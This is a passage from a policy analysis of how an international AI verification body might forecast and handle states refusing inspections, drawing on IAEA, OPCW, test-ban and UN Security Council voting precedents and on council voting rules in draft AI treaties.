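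In the model, each government also has a single, fixed threshold. But Malawi's answer changed when its president did, and in South Africa the government and the courts gave different answers in the same week. If a cabinet refuses a verification body's request, a judge, a parliament or the next government may still be willing to comply.

Three of the five motives for refusing an AI body appear in these cases: protection by a great power, dependence on one, and perceived double standards. In 2009 every case before the ICC came from Africa, and the Security Council had ignored the AU's request, so states could easily share the complaint of unfairness, which had a basis beyond any wish to protect Bashir. The other two motives, fear of espionage and unequal access to technology, hardly appear, but this is weak evidence about AI because neither the Court nor the North Korea panel ever asked to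 inspect laboratories.

The bodies that survived had permanent mandates, and their opponents did not have the votes to change them. By contrast, the UN Security Council had to renew the North Korea panel's mandate every year, and a single permanent member could veto the renewal. A permanent mandate did not guarantee access, however. The OPCW kept its investigators, its budget and the support of most member states throughout, but it could not see Syria's hidden weapons until the government that hid them fell.

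## Can a coming refusal be predicted?

A verification body that expected a government to shut out its inspectors could use its remaining access to install more cameras, and could find out how council members would vote. How much warning it could get depends on the kind of refusal.

Late reports or objections to inspection staff may be signs that a state is about to refuse. Whether other governments will act on a finding depends more on alliances, and there is plenty of data on those. The spread of refusal through a group is the hardest to forecast. In the threshold model, a small change in what one state stands to lose by refusing can determine whether one state refuses or ten do, and there have been only a few group refusals to learn from.

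Council votes are probably the easiest to forecast, because governments tend to vote the same way again. If every member of the IAEA's Board had voted on Iran in September 2026 as it had in June, the count would have been 21 in favour and 3 against. The actual result was 23 to 3.

### What UN votes can show

A new AI council would have no voting history, so a forecaster would have to use votes from another body, usually the UN General Assembly, where almost every state votes on dozens of resolutions a year. The simplest measure is how often two states vote alike, but it can mislead when the agenda changes. Suppose two states agree on 90 per cent of development votes and 30 per cent of nuclear weapons votes. In a year with equal numbers of both, they agree 60 per cent of the time. If nuclear votes make up three-quarters of the next year's agenda, agreement falls to 45 per cent, although neither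 government has changed its position.

Bailey, Strezhnev and Voeten (2017), in *Estimating Dynamic State Preferences from United Nations Voting Data*, tried to solve this problem by giving each state a position on a single line for every year from 1946 to 2012. The line runs from support for the US-led liberal order to opposition to it. In a model of this type, each vote depends on a score:

score = weight of the resolution × state's position + chance

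A state votes yes if its score is above the resolution's upper cut-off, votes no if it is below the lower one, and abstains in between. A computer then looks for the positions, weights and cut-offs that best fit the actual votes. Bailey and colleagues also used the content of the resolutions to make different years comparable, so a change in the agenda should no longer be mistaken for a change in a state's position.

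Bailey and Voeten (2018) report in *A two-dimensional analysis of seventy years of United Nations voting* that scholars often compare such measures with development lending, trade and military disputes. They do not list refusals of inspectors, and a state's position on the line would probably predict those poorly. Iran has opposed the US-led order since 1979, yet it applied the Additional Protocol for five years before stopping in 2021. Russia voted for 14 years to renew the North Korea panel before it vetoed its renewal. Hungary belongs to NATO and the European Union, yet it hosted a man whom the International Criminal Court wanted arrested.

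The estimates should be better at predicting which states would protect a violator once a case reached a council. But they rely on General Assembly votes, which cover a limited range of subjects, and AI may divide states differently, as Kazakhstan's membership of both the American and the Chinese AI groups suggests. Speeches could fill some of the gap. Because the UN Security Council holds few contested votes, Bailey, Lee and Voeten developed a way to estimate states' positions from what their delegates say there (*Estimating State Preferences from United Nations Security Council Speeches*). An AI council's early debates might allow similar estimates before its first difficult vote.

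### Iran's rejected inspectors

A state can object to individual inspectors without refusing inspections. On 16 September 2023, Iran withdrew its acceptance of several inspectors who knew uranium enrichment unusually well. Grossi (2023), in *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, said this removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. He condemned the decision but conceded that the safeguards agreement allowed it.

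Iran's foreign ministry called its exclusion of inspectors retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain (Al-Monitor, *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion*, 2023). Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, was franker in private, telling Grossi that month not to expect progress on a separate monitoring agreement until sanctions ended (Davenport, *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*, 2023).

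Iranian lawmakers voted to suspend cooperation with the agency on 25 June 2025, according to Scoop's *Nuclear Watchdog Chief Announces Breakthrough On Iran Monitoring*. If the rejection of the inspectors was a warning, it came 21 months before the vote, which is ample time to train replacements or agree on a response.

Governments did not use the time well. The four Western states issued a critical statement within days, but the Board took no action at its November 2023 meeting. In June 2024 the Board called on Iran to take the inspectors back, and Eslami replied that Iran's position would not change. That November, Iran tentatively agreed to consider four other experienced inspectors. The Board then passed another critical resolution, and Iran rejected those inspectors in December, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

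Still, the case is a poor test of the signal. Israel and the United States bombed Iran before its parliament voted, and without the bombing Iran might have kept the remaining inspectors. Iran also accepted more frequent checks at its Fordow enrichment plant in the same month that it rejected the four inspectors, so a forecaster at the end of 2024 could have found support for predicting either refusal or cooperation.

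Iran had also done something similar in January 2007, when it barred 38 inspectors after the Security Council imposed sanctions. An Iranian diplomat pointed out that the agency had proposed more than 200 inspectors, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Bans 38 IAEA Inspectors* (2007). A government spokesman called the decision routine and promised further cooperation, and the agency agreed that it still had enough inspectors to do its work. That August, Iran and the agency settled on a plan to resolve old questions. Inspections of declared sites continued for another 18 years, so anyone who took the 2007 ban as a sign of a coming shutdown would have been wrong.

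The two episodes suggest looking at which inspectors a state rejects, as well as how many. The agency could still work after the 2007 ban, but the 2023 decision removed much of its expertise on enrichment, a serious loss whether or not it signaled a coming refusal. Two episodes from one country cannot show how often such rejections are followed by a refusal. Fleming (2007) said in *Statement by IAEA Spokesperson, Melissa Fleming on Iran* that details of inspectors' designation are confidential between the agency and the state. Outsiders therefore cannot count the rejections that were not followed by a refusal.

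A good record of cooperation can also mislead forecasters. In November 2020 Grossi reported no change in Iran's cooperation with monitoring under the 2015 nuclear deal. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), Iran gave the agency eight days' notice the following February that it would stop applying parts of that monitoring, including the Additional Protocol. The cause lay outside the inspections. The United States had left the deal in 2018, and Iran's president said publicly in 2019 that renewed sanctions entitled Iran to reduce its commitments. His statement would have been a better guide to the coming refusal than the inspectors' records.

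### Declarations, dues, joint statements and chips

Late declarations are common, and experience under the Montreal Protocol suggests that many come from governments that lack the staff or the data. A state that denies it owes the information is more worrying. Iran accepted in 2003 that it must send design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. It has since announced new reactors, withheld the designs and told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had suspended the rule, which the agency says Iran cannot do alone.

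In 2022, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found that the amount of uranium at an Iranian conversion plant did not match Iran's declaration. Iran sent corrected figures in February 2024, and the agency considered the discrepancy resolved. But the corrections exposed a shortfall in the records of a laboratory's experiments from the 1990s, and Iran disputed the agency's calculations. If an AI verification body recorded such responses only as "late" or "incomplete", its records would not show whether a state was correcting an error, disputing a measurement or rejecting a duty.

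Unpaid dues and slow visas are weaker signals, since the government may be short of money or clerks. Unpaid dues might mean more if a state that had always paid on time suddenly stopped.

A joint statement can show well in advance that a group of states means to refuse. The African Union's decision on Omar al-Bashir came a year before any member of the Court hosted him. But the decision was a poor guide to what individual states would do, because the first to host him was Chad, which had entered a reservation to it. Threats to leave a treaty are often bargaining. Russia threatened consequences at the chemical weapons inspectorate in 2018 but remained a member. Iran threatened to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty if UN sanctions returned, but stayed in the treaty when they were restored.

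Two possible signals are specific to AI and untested, because no AI treaty exists. The first is a state's new dependence on a single supplier of chips or cloud computing. This could make the state more likely to comply if the supplier supports the treaty, or more likely to refuse if the supplier refuses, so the signal is mainly useful for identifying whose decision to watch. The second is a state's growing ability to make its own chips, which may be a greater concern because an embargo would harm that state less.

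The other signal is stockpiling, because a government that planned to defy the treaty would want to buy chips before other states stopped selling them. But companies also buy early when they expect shortages, tariffs or export controls, and chips may sit in a warehouse because a data center's power connection is late. Satellite images and sales records might therefore reveal a stockpile, but they could not prove what it was for.

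### How the IAEA evaluates a whole state

The IAEA weighs these signals together, using a State Evaluation Group for each country. A country officer leads the group, which includes inspectors, information analysts and, when necessary, laboratory specialists. The group compares everything the agency knows about the state, considers each plausible route to material for a bomb, and lists matters that need follow-up. It reports the results annually.

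*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information used in this work: what states supply, what inspectors collect, and what comes from open sources, the agency's databases and other governments. The method works because analysts can check one stream against another. If a state declares no new facility but a local newspaper describes one, the agency can ask about it long before anyone makes a formal accusation.

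The agency also considers six factors when deciding how to inspect a state: its safeguards agreement and past conclusions about it, its nuclear industry, its system for accounting for material, the practicality of certain inspection methods, its cooperation, and the agency's previous experience there. These can change how often inspectors visit and how closely they look, but they give the agency no new powers. The IAEA (2014) reported that it had such approaches for 53 states. For each of them, it had already concluded that all the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

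State evaluation is mainly used to judge whether a state is complying now. It does not produce a probability that the state will refuse a request next year, although the evidence on cooperation could help forecast a refusal.

Krawec looks for AI equivalents of 24 of the IAEA's tools and judges how feasible each would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon it would be feasible. She takes no position on whether an "IAEA for AI" is a good idea. The one she judges most feasible would copy the agency's Open Source Information System. That software collects news, government publications, scientific papers and social media posts, and updates twice a day. It tags each item by country and uses AI to rank its relevance, and analysts then correct the tags. A version for AI could cover model releases, patents and chip shipments, and independent researchers could build it without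 any government's consent.

She rates voluntary reporting as moderately feasible. States already send the IAEA some trade data voluntarily, and AI developers could publish more about audits, misuse and the computation they use. Voluntary reporting is useful for forecasting because it can decline before anyone breaks a rule. If a state reported monthly for two years and then stopped, that would be an early sign of reluctance.

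Detailed lists of the hardware in each data centre come last, because they need an authority that can demand them. Such lists would make the other two sources much more useful, because inspectors could compare those sources with what the state had declared. Krawec's ratings are judgements about feasibility, and her paper does not test whether the method can predict a refusal. A direct test would need records of many past requests, including those that states quietly granted, and of what the inspectors knew before each reply. Much of that record is confidential, so a treaty body would probably have to run the test itself.

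### Why most warnings would be wrong

Even a fairly accurate warning system would raise many false alarms, because most states grant most requests. Suppose that 5 per cent of requests meet refusal. The system catches 80 per cent of these in advance and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the rest. Out of 1,000 requests, the results would be:

| | State refuses | State complies | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
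| Warning | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No warning | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

chance of refusal after a warning = 40 ÷ 135 = 30%

If states refused 5 per cent of requests, only about three warnings in ten would be correct, and the rest would concern states that were going to comply. If states refused only 1 per cent, the share of correct warnings would fall to about 7 per cent. For nine warnings in ten to be correct at the 5 per cent rate, the system would have to wrongly flag fewer than one in 200 of the requests that states would grant. That seems unlikely to be achievable with evidence as ambiguous as Iran's.

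A request with a warning would still have a 30 per cent chance of refusal, compared with about 1 per cent for a request without one. That difference is enough to justify a private consultation, an offer of technical help or a practice inspection, all of which do little harm to a state that meant to comply. If talks persuaded a quarter of the 40 correctly flagged refusers to comply, the body would need 135 conversations to prevent ten refusals.

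A chip embargo based on the same evidence would punish 95 cooperative governments in order to penalize 40 uncooperative ones that had not yet refused anything. It would also give the cooperative governments a reason to stop cooperating. Penalties therefore need evidence of an actual refusal or violation, even when the forecast looks good.

### Small requests and practice inspections

A body that asks for access only in a crisis learns very little beforehand about who would grant it. States may not even request an inspection. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) write that challenge inspections have historically gone unused when a great power backs the suspected violator, so a body cannot depend on one state to accuse another. They propose routine visits to the most important AI sites and further visits that unusual computing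 activity would trigger automatically. The proposal came from a two-day research workshop, and nobody has yet tried it on AI.

Routine requests would also build up a record. Suppose the body sends every member ten small requests a year, such as the serial numbers of fifty chips or a one-day visit. A willing state is late with 5 per cent of them, while a state that would refuse in a crisis is late with 40 per cent. If a state is late with exactly three of the ten, then:

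likelihood ratio = (0.40³ × 0.60⁷) ÷ (0.05³ × 0.95⁷) ≈ 20.5

So a future refuser is about 20 times more likely than a willing state to produce this record. If the body had put the chance of refusal at 5 per cent, it should now put it at about 52 per cent. The rates are invented, and the calculation treats the three delays as independent, which they would not be if one understaffed office caused them all. The body should ask what caused the delays before it draws conclusions.

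A short-notice practice inspection at a site that nobody suspects would reveal more than paperwork can. Inspectors would learn whether their visas arrived, whether anyone at the gate had authority to open it and whether company lawyers objected to showing code. A willing government could fix any problems before a real inspection, and a government that was reluctant to fix them would have to explain why they remained.

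A government hiding one training run could cooperate fully everywhere else, so a perfect record at civilian data centres would be weak evidence of how it would behave at military ones. Practice inspections should therefore include some military sites, where the government and the inspectors could agree in advance to cover unrelated equipment. If the government later cited secrecy to keep inspectors out of a windowless building, the council could ask why the covers that worked in the practice inspections would not work there.

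### Forecasts that look partisan, leak or come true

Russia has already objected to parts of the IAEA's method. In *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*, Berdennikov (2014) argued that the old rules left little room for political interference because they based inspections on the type of facility and the amount of material. He feared that tailoring inspections to each state would let the agency put pressure on some countries and reward others for loyalty. One of the factors used is a state's cooperation, which he called subjective because the secretariat judges it. He also warned that interested parties might make false allegations against a state, and that intelligence services might use the agency to check their own information.

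The complaint about cooperation is reasonable, even though Russia has its own reasons to want weaker scrutiny of its partners. The secretariat would be grading states on how they responded to its own requests. The IAEA responded by applying uniform procedures, having a committee review every new approach and promising not to shift inspections from one group of states to another. An AI body could go further and score cooperation with counts that any member could check, such as the days a state takes to reply. It should keep UN voting estimates out of decisions about whom to inspect, because using them would mean inspecting governments partly for disagreeing with the United States.

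Berdennikov also wanted the secretariat to disclose the origin of outside information and defend it before the Board. That would help an accused state respond, but it could expose a government's sources and make the forecast public. Even a confidential list of governments that inspectors expect to refuse would probably reach the press, as confidential IAEA reporting has. In February 2026, Newsday quoted a confidential IAEA report that described a letter from Iran calling normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". Letting each state see and correct its own assessment first would at least reduce the damage from errors.

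A forecast can also help cause the refusal it predicts. When Iran rejected the four inspectors in December 2024, it cited the "developments" before the Board's November session in its letter. This may have been an excuse, but Iran did show further reluctance after being pressed about an earlier sign of it. The danger is greater when several states are hesitant, because each could learn from a leaked list which others might join it in refusing. Forecasts are also hard to judge afterwards, because a warning that prevents a refusal by leading to successful talks will look like a false alarm.

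The safest way to act on a forecast of refusal may be to apply the same measures to every member. If every member hosted a practice inspection each year, the body could begin with the states it was worried about and some others chosen at random, so that a leaked schedule would reveal little about its forecast.

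## How many states does it take to block an inspection?

A council usually has to vote before inspectors can visit a suspected site. If friendly states can defeat the request in that vote, the suspected state never has to refuse it. How many friendly states it needs depends on the voting rule. Under an approval rule, an inspection goes ahead only if enough council members vote for it. Under a stop rule, it goes ahead unless enough members vote against it. Negotiators also call these green-light and red-light rules.

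When an approval rule requires a fixed number of votes in favour, the blocking minority, meaning the smallest group that can prevent the decision, is:

blocking minority = council members − votes needed + 1

When an inspection needs a set number of votes in favour, opponents can block it by abstaining or missing the meeting. Under a stop rule, the inspection goes ahead unless enough members vote against it, so opponents must turn up and vote no, and a member who stays away helps it go ahead.

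### The test ban and the chemical weapons treaty

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test-Ban Treaty is not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it first and several, including the United States and China, have not. If it were in force, any state party could request an on-site inspection after a suspected nuclear explosion. The treaty's 51-member executive council would have 96 hours to decide, and at least 30 members would have to vote in favour, so 22 could block the inspection.

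*Article IV*, an analysis of the treaty's verification rules on the Federation of American Scientists website, describes the figure of 30 as the end of a long dispute. Some negotiators wanted inspectors to go automatically unless the council objected in time. Others wanted the council to approve each inspection first, some of them by a two-thirds majority. The council has 51 members, so 30 is halfway between a simple majority (26) and two thirds (34).

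Once the inspectors are in the country, the default changes to letting them continue. They must send a progress report within 25 days, and the inspection then continues unless 26 members vote within 72 hours to end it. Drilling for radioactive samples, however, requires 26 votes in favour.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets an inspection go ahead unless the executive council votes to stop it. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty sends its request to the council and the director-general at the same time, and preparations start at once. The suspected state may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team arrives. The council also has 12 hours to call the inspection off. This takes the votes of three quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, and they must consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside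 the treaty.

| Decision | Rule | Fewest members who can prevent it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test ban: start an inspection | 30 of 51 in favour | 22 |
| Test ban: continue after the progress report | Continues unless 26 of 51 vote against | 26 |
| Test ban: drill for samples | 26 of 51 in favour | 26 |
| Chemical weapons: start a challenge inspection | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 vote against | 31 |

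Stopping an inspection would take 31 votes on the OPCW's council, and that many would be very hard to find. Even if all 24 states that opposed the OPCW's 2018 decision on Syria had sat on its council, they would have been seven votes short.

Under an approval rule, states that abstain can do more to block an inspection than states that vote against it. The IAEA Board's finding against Iran in June 2025 passed with 19 votes from its 35 members. If the Board had required support from the same share of its members as the test ban council does, the finding would have needed 21 votes and failed, mainly because 13 members abstained or did not vote.

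The chemical weapons treaty's rule for stopping an inspection covers only the decision to inspect. According to the OPCW's *Executive Council* web page, the council usually works by consensus, but decisions of substance generally need a two-thirds majority. That is 28 of the 41 members, so 14 can block a finding that a state has broken the treaty. In July 2020, the council voted to order Syria to declare its remaining weapons, with 29 votes in favor, one more than it needed. An inspection could therefore go ahead over the objections of 30 council members, and 14 of them could then stop the council from reaching any conclusion about what the inspectors found.

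### Why nobody has requested a chemical challenge inspection

The chemical weapons treaty took effect in 1997, but as of early December 2026 no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. Successive review conferences have told the secretariat to stay ready for one, and the OPCW was still issuing notes on its readiness in July 2025.

Governments have suspected violations that a challenge inspection could investigate. Britain accused Russia of making the nerve agent that poisoned a former Russian spy in Salisbury, England, in 2018. Challenge inspections are meant to find secret production sites, but Britain only asked the OPCW to test samples on British soil. In November 2026 Britain called Russia the gravest threat to the treaty, citing its use of riot control agents in Ukraine as well as earlier poisonings. As a next step, it proposed in the Department for Energy Security &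 Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* that the OPCW identify those responsible.

The kind of investigation Ukraine requested in July 2025 is harder to get through a vote than a challenge inspection. The head of the OPCW responded by inviting Ukraine to talk to other members, a majority of whom might have to agree, according to a Reuters report reprinted in CBW Magazine (2025). Ukraine had a good reason to choose this route, since the evidence is on its own battlefield, where it can invite investigators. Still, governments have repeatedly preferred procedures that need many votes to the challenge inspection, which needs none.

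So the voting rule cannot explain why nobody has used challenge inspections. Russia would have needed 31 votes to block one, and for part of the time they have gone unused, it had no vote itself. Members voted it off the council for the first time in 2023, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank (FDD 2024).

The more likely explanation is that an accuser takes a large risk for an uncertain gain. It has to submit the information behind its suspicion, which may expose an agent or a satellite's capabilities. It may also face a retaliatory request to inspect its own laboratories. The suspected state can take up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive to give them access within the site, and may cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. If the inspectors find nothing, the suspected state can claim innocence. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the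 council must also consider whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, whether it should pay some of the costs.

A member can also ask another to explain itself, which is easier than requesting an inspection, and the other must reply within ten days. In October 2021, 45 states used this procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia responded with questions of its own.

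Andersson Sundén and colleagues, writing for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, blame the protection that great powers give violators. Syria, which had Russia's backing, fits this explanation well. Western governments accused it openly, but none requested a challenge inspection.

But they list no cases to support the claim, and patronage cannot be the whole explanation, because nobody has used the procedure against an unprotected state either. Libya under Muammar Gaddafi concealed shells filled with mustard agent after joining the treaty, and the world learned of them only when his successors declared them in 2011. Other governments may not have known about the shells. A long period without requests probably also discourages new ones, since the first state to request an inspection would be making a far more dramatic accusation than the treaty's drafters intended.

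### The count in the draft superintelligence agency

A challenge inspection by the proposed International Superintelligence Agency would need a majority vote in the agency's 15-member council, which includes the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Article III of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* sets the quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid vote, at two thirds, or ten members.

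If all 15 members attend and vote, eight votes against a request defeat it. The five permanent members could block a request with three of the ten elected members, while Russia and China alone would need six. Since half of the elected seats are up for election every year, a government that expects an inspection could campaign for friendly candidates.

Six members can also block an inspection by boycotting the meeting. They would lose a vote by nine to six, but if they stay away, the council is one member short of its quorum of ten and cannot meet. The five permanent members cannot do this alone, because the ten elected members are enough for a quorum, but they need only one elected member to join them. Article III does not provide for a second meeting with a lower quorum. The boycott would not have to last long, since a large training run can finish within days.

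The draft is also unclear about what counts as a majority. Article X of the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft requires "a majority of the Executive Council" for a challenge inspection, which most naturally means eight of the 15 members. But Article III requires a majority of members "present and voting" on matters of substance, which leaves out those who abstain. If six members supported an inspection, three opposed it and six abstained, the request would fail under the first rule and pass under the second.

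| Rule | What happens to the request |
| --- | --- |
| Majority of all 15 members | Fails, with six of the eight votes it needs |
| Majority of those voting | Passes by six votes to three |
| Chemical-style stop rule, with 12 votes needed to stop | Goes ahead, with only three votes against |
| Consensus | Fails |
| Any rule with the quorum of ten, if the undecided six stay away | No vote takes place |

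Supporters outnumber opponents by two to one throughout, and the undecided states determine the result. The choice between the two readings therefore matters for an AI body, because many governments would have no frontier AI of their own and strong reasons not to offend the United States or China.

### A council of two

MIRI's later agreement would make an inspection much easier to block. In its Appendix A, Scher and colleagues require consensus between the council's first two members, the United States and China, for every decision to act, including a challenge inspection. Either state could therefore block an inspection alone, even one of a data centre on its own territory, because nothing in the article excludes the accused from the decision.

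At declared sites, American and Chinese inspectors must both give written approval before any training run above the lower compute threshold. If they disagree, the run cannot go ahead, whereas disagreement over a suspected secret data centre blocks the inspection. This arrangement suits two powers that mainly worry about each other's known facilities. To find hidden sites, each would rely on its own intelligence services, and the agreement gives both countries all the information that the technical body receives.

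Scher and colleagues expect the council to grow, and each new member would bring another veto. If every member had an independent 10 per cent chance of objecting to a given inspection, a council of two would approve 81 per cent of inspections and a council of ten only 35 per cent. Real objections would not be independent, but adding vetoes would have a similar effect.

Members could not easily correct a bad voting rule in the earlier treaty draft. Under Article XIV of the draft in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the secretariat can change technical definitions with a majority vote of the council, but a change to the voting procedures is an amendment. A third of members must support considering an amendment, and all must accept it. If the council recommends the amendment, it takes effect unless a member rejects it within 90 days, so one state can still block it under this stop rule.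 A state that benefits from the six-absentee loophole could keep it open for as long as the state remained a member.

Only the council can amend the later agreement. Other countries may suggest amendments, but the United States and China could change the voting rule whenever they both wanted to. This is more flexible, but every other government would have to accept rules that two states can rewrite without its consent.

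### Snapback: a stop rule for sanctions

The UN Security Council has tried a stop rule for restoring sanctions, a more serious step than an inspection. In July 2015 it unanimously adopted Resolution 2231, which endorsed the nuclear deal with Iran and ended earlier UN sanctions. The Western governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could have vetoed an ordinary resolution to do so. The negotiators therefore arranged for the Council to vote on whether to keep the sanctions lifted, rather than on whether to restore them.

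Any state that took part in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was significant non-performance. If the Council didn't adopt a resolution within 30 days to keep the sanctions lifted, the old sanctions returned automatically, which is why diplomats called the procedure "snapback". A single permanent member, whose veto can normally prevent sanctions, could therefore restore them by vetoing that resolution.

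Russia and China accepted this procedure in 2015, which shows that great powers will sometimes give up a veto. It probably helped that it applied only to Iran, expired after ten years and did not apply retroactively to contracts that companies had already signed.

The United States was the first to try to restore UN sanctions on Iran. In August 2020, two years after leaving the nuclear deal, it notified the Security Council that Iran was in breach. Thirteen of the other 14 members objected that a country that had left the deal was no longer a participant, and the Council's president declined to act. A month later the United States announced that the sanctions were back in force, but almost no other government treated them that way.

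Britain, France and Germany had never left the Iran nuclear deal. They sent their notification on 28 August 2025, and on 19 September the Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Russia, China, Pakistan and Algeria voted in favour, nine members voted against and two abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one failed without a veto. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the return of sanctions by six months failed by the same margin. The sanctions came back on the night of 27 September, three weeks before the procedure would have expired.

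Russia and China denied that this had any legal effect. They argued that the three European governments had broken the deal themselves by keeping sanctions they had promised to lift, and had not followed its procedure for settling disputes. In October 2025 both countries joined Iran in telling the UN that Resolution 2231 had ended on schedule.

The resolution's wording favours the Europeans. It requires only that a participant believe there has been a serious breach and notify the Council, even if that participant has breached the deal itself. But Russia's position has some basis, because most of the Council ignored an American notification in 2020 after deciding that the United States had no right to make it. That precedent made the next notification easier to question.

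The European Union reinstated its own measures within two days. Russia and China did not regard the UN sanctions as binding, and in September 2026 they vetoed the panel of experts that would have monitored the sanctions. Snapback could restore the prohibitions without a vote in favour, but renewing the panel's mandate required an ordinary resolution, which Russia and China could veto. The procedure produced the decision its designers wanted, but could not make Russia and China carry it out or get Iran to open its bombed sites.

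### Rules that would be harder to block

An AI treaty could use several rules that make blocking an inspection harder. The objection to all of them is that great powers may not join a body they cannot block. Scher and colleagues themselves expect the permanent members of the Security Council and other strong states to join only if an agreement serves their security and economic interests. The objection is more serious for rules that would take more blocking power away from these states.

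Excluding the accused state from the vote would change little when an inspection needs a fixed number of votes in favour. If it needs eight from a council of 15, the accused state is not going to supply one of them, so seven other members can block the request whether or not the accused can vote. Exclusion can help when the council counts only the votes cast. If seven of the other members support an inspection, six oppose it and one abstains, the accused state's vote against it would produce a tie and defeat the request.

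Excluding the accuser as well, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, can make an inspection harder to approve. Eight votes would then have to come from 13 members, so six could block it. The test ban treaty lets both states take part in the council's debate "without voting". If that applies to states with council seats, 30 votes would have to come from the other 49 members, and the number needed to block an inspection would fall from 22 to 20.

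Great powers might well accept being barred from voting on their own cases in a large council, because each would lose only one vote and could still count on its allies. All five permanent members of the UN Security Council have accepted this rule in the chemical weapons treaty. They have been less willing to give up a veto. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Security Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but permanent members have mostly ignored this. If the council consisted only of the United States and China, barring the accused state from voting would let the accuser decide alone, which neither is likely to accept.

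The quorum loophole is easier to close, but the treaty would have to both remove the quorum and count only the votes cast. If a request still needed eight of 15 votes, a boycott by six members would leave supporters needing eight of the remaining nine. If only votes cast counted, a boycott would help the other side, as happened in 1950. The Soviet Union was boycotting the Security Council over China's seat when North Korea invaded South Korea, and the Council recommended military help for the South before the Soviet delegate returned in August.

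A great power could reasonably object that two or three states might then order an inspection of its laboratories while everyone else was away. Requiring a minimum number of yes votes would answer much of this objection. If a request needed more yes votes than no votes, and at least six yes votes, opponents would need eight no votes or ten absentees to defeat it. Great powers would lose little under this rule, since they can protect themselves by attending.

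Requiring a three-quarters vote to stop an inspection would take more power from the five permanent members. In a council of 15, opponents would need 12 votes, so the five acting together would still need seven of the ten elected members. The chemical weapons treaty, which has this rule, is the best evidence that great powers can accept it, because the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all joined. But the 1998 US law implementing the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection that could threaten national security, although the treaty gives no state such a right. Nobody has tested what would happen if a president used this power.

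However, when governments negotiated the test ban three years after signing the chemical weapons treaty, they considered a stop rule for nuclear inspections but chose to require 30 votes in favour of an inspection. Frontier AI is probably closer to the nuclear case, because the great powers had largely decided that they could do without chemical weapons, and none of them has decided that about AI. A compromise might change the default between stages of an inspection, as the test ban does. The council could use a stop rule for a short visit to count chips and measure electricity use, and require approval before inspectors examined code.

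Even if a great power still refused to admit inspectors, a stop rule would change what other governments learned. Under an approval rule, a great power can let its allies vote down the request and truthfully say that it never refused an inspection. A stop rule would force it to turn the inspectors away itself, and other states could then weigh its reasons.

Neither rule helps if nobody makes the accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual computing activity trigger inspections automatically. No government would then have to accuse a powerful state or its client, and the inspected government could not so easily portray the visit as a rival's plot.

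Somebody still has to decide what counts as abnormal. Under the treaty draft, that would probably be a technical definition that needs a council majority, so states could move their fight from the inspection to the trigger. The line also has to be fairly high. Suppose a country has 500 monitored sites and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of a false alarm in any week:

false alarms per year = 500 × 52 × 0.001 = 26

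If automatic visits counted towards the draft's yearly limit of 20 challenge inspections per country, innocent faults would use it up before the year was over. A government with a secret training run could even use up the limit early in the year by causing harmless anomalies elsewhere. Exempting automatic visits from the limit would solve this, but large countries with many data centres would then face the most inspections, with no cap on automatic visits.

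These countries are also the best able to stay out of an agreement, and the test ban treaty suggests they would resist an automatic trigger for inspections. Such a trigger would have been feasible in principle, because the treaty's planned monitoring network has 337 facilities that detect signs of nuclear explosions. Yet under the treaty, a state must request an inspection and the council decides whether to approve it. According to FAS, the treaty's secretariat is not allowed to say whether a member has complied.

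## How much can be verified without the state's consent?

A training run can finish while a council is still arranging to discuss it. Take 10,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and assume that they achieve 40 per cent of that speed in practice:

operations per second = 10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18

time to reach 10^24 FLOP = 10^24 ÷ (4 × 10^18) = 250,000 seconds, or 2.9 days

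Both MIRI drafts ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times that limit, would take about 72 days on 200,000 chips. In Iran's latest case, 15 months passed between the finding of non-compliance in June 2025 and the referral in September 2026. In that time, 10,000 chips of the same type could have completed more than 150 runs at the MIRI limit.

If a satellite or an informant exposed the 72-day run in its second week, other governments would have about two months to act before it finished. The three-day run will usually be over before anyone outside the building knows about it. Stopping it requires either a monitor already in place, with someone ready to act on its alarm, or chips that stop automatically.

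### Who could switch each method off

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the access they require. A state can use some on its own, some need entry to the suspected state's sites, and others need rules about how companies design chips. When a state refuses, it also matters who can withdraw cooperation after the treaty is in force.

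| Method | Who could end it later | Stage of development |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Satellite images | Nobody in the suspected state | In use for other treaties |
| Intelligence, customs and bank records | The governments that collect them | In use for other purposes |
| Electricity records | The power company or its government | In use for other purposes |
| Chip tracking | The few states that produce chips | One company's tool covers part of its own sales |
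| Inspectors and cameras | The host | Ready to use |
| Network and power sensors; reruns of declared work | The host | Mostly unbuilt |
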